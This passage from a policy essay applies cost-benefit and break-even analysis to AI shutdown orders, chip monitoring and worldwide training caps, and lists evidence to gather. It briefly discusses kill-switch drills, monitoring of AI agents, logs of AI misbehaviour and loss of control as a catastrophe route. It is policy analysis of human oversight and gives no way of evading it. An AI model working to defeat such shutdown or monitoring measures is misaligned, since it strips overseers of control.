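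Maldonado would also require officials to show that a dangerous ability isn't already available from open-weight or foreign models. In June this test might have prevented the order. It would stop governments from imposing restrictions that bring no security. But if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, each could cite the other's model as already available, and officials could restrict neither. Under a better test, officials would estimate how much harm an order would prevent given what else was available, and could act against both companies at once.

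Built-in chip controls need different protections. A legislature could allow location checks but forbid any means of disabling a chip remotely, and could bar officials from using a chip register for unrelated investigations. If it did allow remote disabling, it could split the key between two independent bodies, as in Clipper, so that both had to agree. This would make abuse by one official harder, though it wouldn't protect against a design flaw.

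The main objection to all these procedures is that a real emergency might not leave time for notice and argument. A time limit on emergency orders would answer much of this objection. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company can appeal only after the order takes effect, and the order never expires. A law could instead let officials suspend a model immediately for three days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Under such a law, the Commerce Department would have had to show a court its evidence by Monday, June 15.

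## What a cost-benefit analysis would have to show

A judge reviewing a shutdown order would ask whether officials had good grounds for that order. American regulators normally use cost-benefit analysis to answer wider questions, such as whether officials should have the power at all. It works best for things like smokestacks and car brakes, whose harms officials can count. Counter-terrorism officials have had to adapt it to very rare attacks, a problem much closer to the one with AI.

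### The procedure

Agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major regulations for the president. OMB replaced the 2003 version in November 2023, but a January 2025 order (White House, 2025) required OMB to reinstate it. The 2003 version has applied again since February 2025.

The change matters more for AI than for most subjects. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 text recommended counting gains and losses worldwide. It also set a default discount rate of 2% a year, which makes later benefits count for less. Under the 2003 text, agencies concentrate on people in the United States and discount at 3% and 7%. At 2%, preventing a death 20 years from now counts 67% as much as preventing one today, but at 7% it counts only 26% as much. An official who expects a disaster in the 2040s would therefore find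 it much harder to justify spending money on prevention now than in 2024.

Ideally an agency does a full cost-benefit analysis. If it can count the benefits but not price them, it can do a cost-effectiveness analysis instead. If it can't count them, it can use break-even analysis, which the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) describes as finding how much value society must place on a rule's benefits for them to outweigh its costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of a rule that costs $105 million a year and makes rivers cleaner. Officials only have to judge whether the improvement is worth $105 million a year, without putting a price on clean rivers.

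Whichever method it uses, the agency is supposed to show why the rule is necessary, compare the rule with the main alternatives, and explain how it would produce the benefits. If the rule's economic effects exceed $1 billion a year, the agency must also present a formal analysis of the uncertainties.

These duties apply to agencies that write major rules, generally those with an effect of $100 million a year or more. They don't apply to Congress, to treaty negotiators or to an official who sends a letter to one company. The rules that the Secretary of Homeland Security would write under the AI Kill Switch Act might need an analysis, but individual shutdown orders probably wouldn't. James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Rules for Robots* that Congress should follow the same steps, because a hasty statute can constrain regulators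 for years.

### Break-even analysis for terrorism

Timothy McVeigh made the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb from ammonium nitrate fertiliser. When the Department of Homeland Security later proposed controls on the chemical, it couldn't estimate how many bombings they would prevent. Instead, as the National Academies explain, it compared the cost of the controls with the cost of the 1995 bombing and calculated how often they would have to prevent such an attack to cover their cost.

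The bombing killed 168 people. If each life is worth $13 million, the deaths alone cost about $2.2 billion. Controls that cost $100 million a year would pay for themselves if they prevented one such bombing every 22 years. Nobody knows how often the controls would prevent one, but most people can form a view on whether once every 22 years is plausible.

The calculation assumes that the controls work. A terrorist who can't get the chemicals might use a gun or a vehicle instead, or go somewhere else, and nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, scored one airport-security rule. It gave the government four points out of five for its handling of uncertainty, which included break-even figures for four kinds of attack, but no points for evidence that earlier aircraft rules had worked. A wider Mercatus study found most of the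 department's regulatory analyses seriously incomplete.

Break-even analysis can also count against a policy. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, John Mueller and Mark Stewart applied it to the increase in US domestic security spending after 2001. They found that to be worth the expense, the new measures would have had to stop 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, each causing $100 million of damage.

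Such an answer is useful because it is obviously too high. A less extreme figure is harder to interpret unless someone can put limits on the unknown quantity. Cass Sunstein favours break-even analysis, though *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a law-review article, criticises his enthusiasm as going beyond official policy. He suggests borrowing a limit from elsewhere, for instance by using the value of a life as a ceiling on the value of preventing an injury. For extinction, there is no larger harm from which to borrow a ceiling.

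Officials can also compare the break-even figure with the total risk. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* combined the break-even method with a probabilistic model of terrorism to assess a rule on travel documents at land borders. Suppose such a model puts the average loss from terrorism at $5 billion a year. A rule that costs $500 million a year must remove a tenth of the risk to break even. If the average loss is only $600 million, the rule must remove five-sixths of it, which few rules could do. Officials can therefore start a break-even analysis without a risk model, but they need at least a rough one to decide whether the answer is realistic.

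### What companies would pay

Compliance costs are usually the easiest part to estimate, since accountants can work out how many people and machines a rule will require. In the United States, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports on large training runs and computing clusters in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The government estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which thought quarterly reports too burdensome and asked for annual ones.

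Reporting would be cheap even on a very pessimistic reading of that estimate. If 20 companies each spent 5,000 hours on every quarterly report, at $150 an hour, the total would be $60 million a year. The rule would pay for itself if it helped prevent one $100 million accident every 20 months.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average "high-risk" system priced at about €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. But "high-risk" refers to products such as software that screens job applicants, and the EU added its rules for general-purpose models later. The figures are therefore of little use for estimating the cost of building a reliable off switch for a leading model.

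None of these estimates includes the harm to customers when a service goes offline or the value lost when inventions are delayed. For a shutdown or a worldwide cap on training, these would probably be the largest costs.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a regime of chip monitoring and training limits costs the United States $50 billion a year, and that the disaster it is meant to prevent would kill all 340 million Americans. At $13 million each, the loss is $4.42 quadrillion. The break-even point is

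required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ loss = $50 billion ÷ $4.42 quadrillion

or about 1 in 88,000. The Department of Transportation's value for 2024 was slightly higher, at $13.7 million a life, which changes the answer to 1 in 93,000.

The official value of a life comes from what people pay to avoid small dangers. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they are together paying $13 million to prevent one death. Applied to the whole population, that value gives a loss of $4.42 quadrillion, which is about 150 times the country's annual output and more than any country could pay to save itself. But the $50 billion regime would cost each American only $147 a year, which is a fair price by the standards of ordinary safety rules if it lowers that person's chance of dying by 1 in 88,000. Counting foreigners or future generations would make the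 required reduction in risk smaller.

For the second case, suppose a shutdown law costs $500 million a year and each incident does $100 million of damage, the economic threshold in Lieu's bill. The law would have to prevent five such incidents a year to cover its cost. The bill's alternative threshold, ten deaths, is valued at $130 million, so the two thresholds are roughly equal.

In practice, the law would have to be used in more than five incidents a year to break even, because an emergency order comes after an incident has begun and can only limit the remaining damage. If each order prevents half of the $100 million in damage, the break-even point is ten incidents a year. If officials also order two mistaken shutdowns a year that cost $50 million each, it rises to twelve.

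| Harm to prevent | $500 million a year | $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents of $100 million each | 5 a year | 500 a year |
| A disaster that kills 100,000 people | Cut yearly chance by 1 in 2,600 | Cut yearly chance by 1 in 26 |
| The death of everyone in the United States | Cut yearly chance by 1 in 8.8 million | Cut yearly chance by 1 in 88,000 |
| The death of everyone in the world, at the American value of a life | Cut yearly chance by 1 in 210 million | Cut yearly chance by 1 in 2.1 million |

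Whether a $500 million shutdown law looks worth its cost therefore depends on which harm its supporters have in mind. Ordinary incidents would have to become quite common to justify the cost, and the public could check whether they had. If the aim is to prevent extinction, the law would only have to lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 8.8 million, but no experiment could detect a change that small.

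### Whether the policy helps at all

When extinction is at stake, a policy's cost can matter much less than whether the policy raises or lowers the risk. Suppose the $50 billion regime would change the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, but nobody is sure in which direction. It might lower the chance by exposing a secret project, or raise it by pushing research into a country that takes fewer precautions. The regime passes the test if the government is at least 56% confident that it would help. If the possible change is 1 in 1,000, the required confidence falls to 50.6%.

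A regime can also reduce one catastrophic risk while increasing another. Broughel recommends "risk-risk analysis", in which officials compare the dangers a policy reduces with those it creates, and notes that a global totalitarian government would itself be an existential threat. Suppose the regime cuts the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, a gain worth $442 billion a year. If it raises the yearly chance of permanent tyranny by the same amount, and tyranny is just as bad as extinction, the two effects cancel out and the country is left with the regime's $50 billion cost. If tyranny is half as bad, the regime does more harm than good once it raises the yearly chance of tyranny by more than about 1 in 5,600.

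People disagree about how bad tyranny would be by comparison, partly because its victims might one day overthrow it. Scher and colleagues would add that an unregulated race could lead to tyranny too. A cost-benefit analysis would therefore have to estimate the chance of tyranny with and without the policy, and count only the difference.

### Pascal's mugging

Broughel objects to arguments that use tiny probabilities to justify huge expense. The objection is known as Pascal's mugging, after a story by Bostrom in which an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a minuscule chance that he is telling the truth seems to make the offer worth accepting. Broughel says people use the same reasoning to shut down debate about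 AI policy, since they can defend any cost by saying that it might save humanity.

He would set the multiplication aside and ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. If such evidence appears, he accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to devote significant resources to the danger. For example, he would support legal limits on AI software that was likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

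The usual reply is that the risk of extinction from AI isn't tiny. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, but that number seems to come from a different survey, because the 2022 survey only asked whether respondents agreed with a statement. They also say most experts who warn of extinction consider the risk unclear rather than high.

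The table below tests this reply with a break-even analysis. It spreads each of three estimates of the total risk evenly over 75 years and shows how much of the risk a policy would have to remove for its benefits to equal its costs. The lowest estimate is the upper end of Yann LeCun's, and the middle one comes from forecasters with strong track records.

| Total risk over 75 years | Yearly risk | Share that a $500 million law must remove | Share that a $50 billion regime must remove |
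|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 750,000 | 8.5% | More than all of it |
| 0.38% | About 1 in 20,000 | 0.2% | 22% |
| 10% | 1 in 750 | Less than 0.01% | 0.8% |

Some costs would therefore be too high to justify. If LeCun is right about the risk, the $50 billion regime would cost more than its benefits are worth even if it worked perfectly, at least when the analysis counts only Americans now alive. At the forecasters' estimate, the regime must remove more than a fifth of the risk to justify its cost, which is a lot to expect of a policy that smugglers and foreign governments will try to evade. A 10% risk is too large to be fairly compared to the mugger's promise. But Broughel can still ask for evidence that the policy works, because a policy may do very little to reduce a large risk.

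Comparing alternatives also shows whether a policy's extra cost is justified. Suppose that inspecting a few dozen companies costs $1 billion a year and removes 20% of the risk, while the $50 billion regime removes 22%. At the forecasters' estimate of the risk, the large regime roughly breaks even on its own. Compared with the inspections, however, it costs an extra $49 billion to remove another 2% of the risk, a benefit worth about $4.5 billion. A government would miss this if it analysed only its preferred policy, which Broughel says is a common mistake among regulators.

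His own default is resilience. He sets out eight scenarios that differ in how dangerous advanced AI is and how feasible it is to control, and finds that resilience clearly wins in four and prevention in none. But in those four scenarios, advanced AI is impossible or harmless, or the controls can't work. He leaves the choice open in the other four, and he doesn't estimate how likely any of the eight is.

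### A standby power and a worldwide cap

A standby power, such as the one in Lieu's bill, costs little while nobody uses it. Companies pay to build and maintain off switches, but customers lose nothing until an official issues an order. If emergencies turn out to be rare, honest officials will issue few orders and the total cost will stay low. The bill's supporters therefore don't need a precise estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. They do have to show that officials would hear of an emergency in time, that an order would reach the system causing the harm, and that mistakes and abuses would be uncommon. They could show much of this with drills and past cases.

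A worldwide cap on training would cost something every year, whether or not the danger is real. If it lowered annual American growth by half a percentage point, an economy of about $30 trillion would lose $150 billion in the first year and roughly $1.5 trillion in the tenth. To justify the tenth year's cost, the cap would have to cut that year's chance of extinction by about 1 in 2,900. Even a perfect cap would not achieve this at the forecasters' estimate of the risk, and if the total risk were 10%, the cap would need to remove about a quarter of it. An agency that counted the whole world would have to include other countries' lost growth as well as their lives. That would probably favour the cap, since most people outside the United States have less income to lose.

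Supporters of a cap must also show that the danger comes mainly from models above the limit and that enough other countries would comply. A delay can also cause deaths. Broughel cites golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. European rules on modified crops may have delayed it by as much as ten years.

To accept a licensing scheme for AI, Broughel would want it to have an expiry date and a rule that made renewal difficult without strong evidence of success. The same terms would suit a standby power well, because a few years of drills and real incidents would provide that evidence. They would suit a cap less well, because if no catastrophe happened in three years, supporters would credit the cap and opponents would say there had never been any danger. Countries might also use the time before the cap expired to prepare for a race.

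### The evidence to collect

A serious analysis would need at least rough answers to seven questions, though nobody needs to settle every number before acting. Companies or governments already hold much of the necessary data.

1. How likely is a catastrophe by each route? A single figure for "AI risk" is of little use, because a chip register might hinder a secret training project and do nothing about a criminal with an open-weight model. Analysts could make separate estimates for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and use fault trees, diagrams that show which safeguards must fail for a disaster to happen. Besides the figures that police and insurers hold on cyberattacks, AI companies have logs of misbehaviour and government testing institutes have results from controlled trials. Where experts have to fill the gaps, the government should ask sceptics as well as worriers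 and publish their reasons.

2. How much would the policy reduce that risk? For a shutdown power, officials could hold unannounced drills and time how long a company takes to stop every copy of a model. They could also go through past incidents and ask when they would have found out and whether the law would have let them act. For chip monitoring, a government could hide a cluster of 1,000 chips and see whether inspectors found it. Developers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers hold the records, and intelligence agencies know how well earlier searches for secret sites have worked. A cap needs stronger evidence here, because one undetected project might defeat it.

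3. What would companies pay to comply? Regulators could ask them for estimates, then compare those with audited spending after a year. Some real figures already exist, such as the 20% of extra computing that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Companies have a reason to exaggerate when they are fighting a rule and to play down the cost when they want to appear responsible, so an auditor should see the accounts.

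4. What would a false alarm cost, and how often would one happen? Analysts could start with the June 2026 outage by surveying customers and comparing how much work they completed before, during and after it. Anthropic and its cloud partners hold the usage records, but only the customers know what went wrong when the model disappeared. To estimate the number of false alarms, officials could apply a law's definition of an incident to a year of company logs and count the harmless events that it would have caught. This matters most for a standby power, whose main cost comes from its use.

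5. What would people lose if useful AI arrived late? For a short suspension, the answer is the difference between the suspended model and the next best one, which developers could measure on customers' real tasks. A cap requires a forecast of what models above the limit would have achieved. Drug companies and health regulators have data on how much AI shortens the search for treatments, and statistical agencies can measure its effect on productivity. The forecast would be very uncertain for a ban that lasted decades, and its supporters should give a range.

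6. How likely are officials to misuse the power? Researchers could list every use of comparable powers, including export-control letters, supply-chain designations and internet shutdowns, and count how many the courts later overturned or officials failed to justify. Court records and civil-liberties groups would supply many of the cases. Government departments hold the secret ones, so an inspector general would have to review those. No such count can give the chance of lasting tyranny, but historians and political scientists could judge which safeguards have survived a determined leader. The review should cover what companies do with unsupervised control of AI as well.

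7. How much dangerous work would move elsewhere? After a new limit takes effect, analysts could track chip shipments, foreign cloud rentals, researchers who change countries, and downloads of models from places without the limit. Chip makers, customs agencies, cloud companies and model-sharing platforms each hold part of this. A standby power would probably move little work unless officials used it often. A cap in one country could move a great deal, so its supporters should agree in advance how much movement would make them abandon it.
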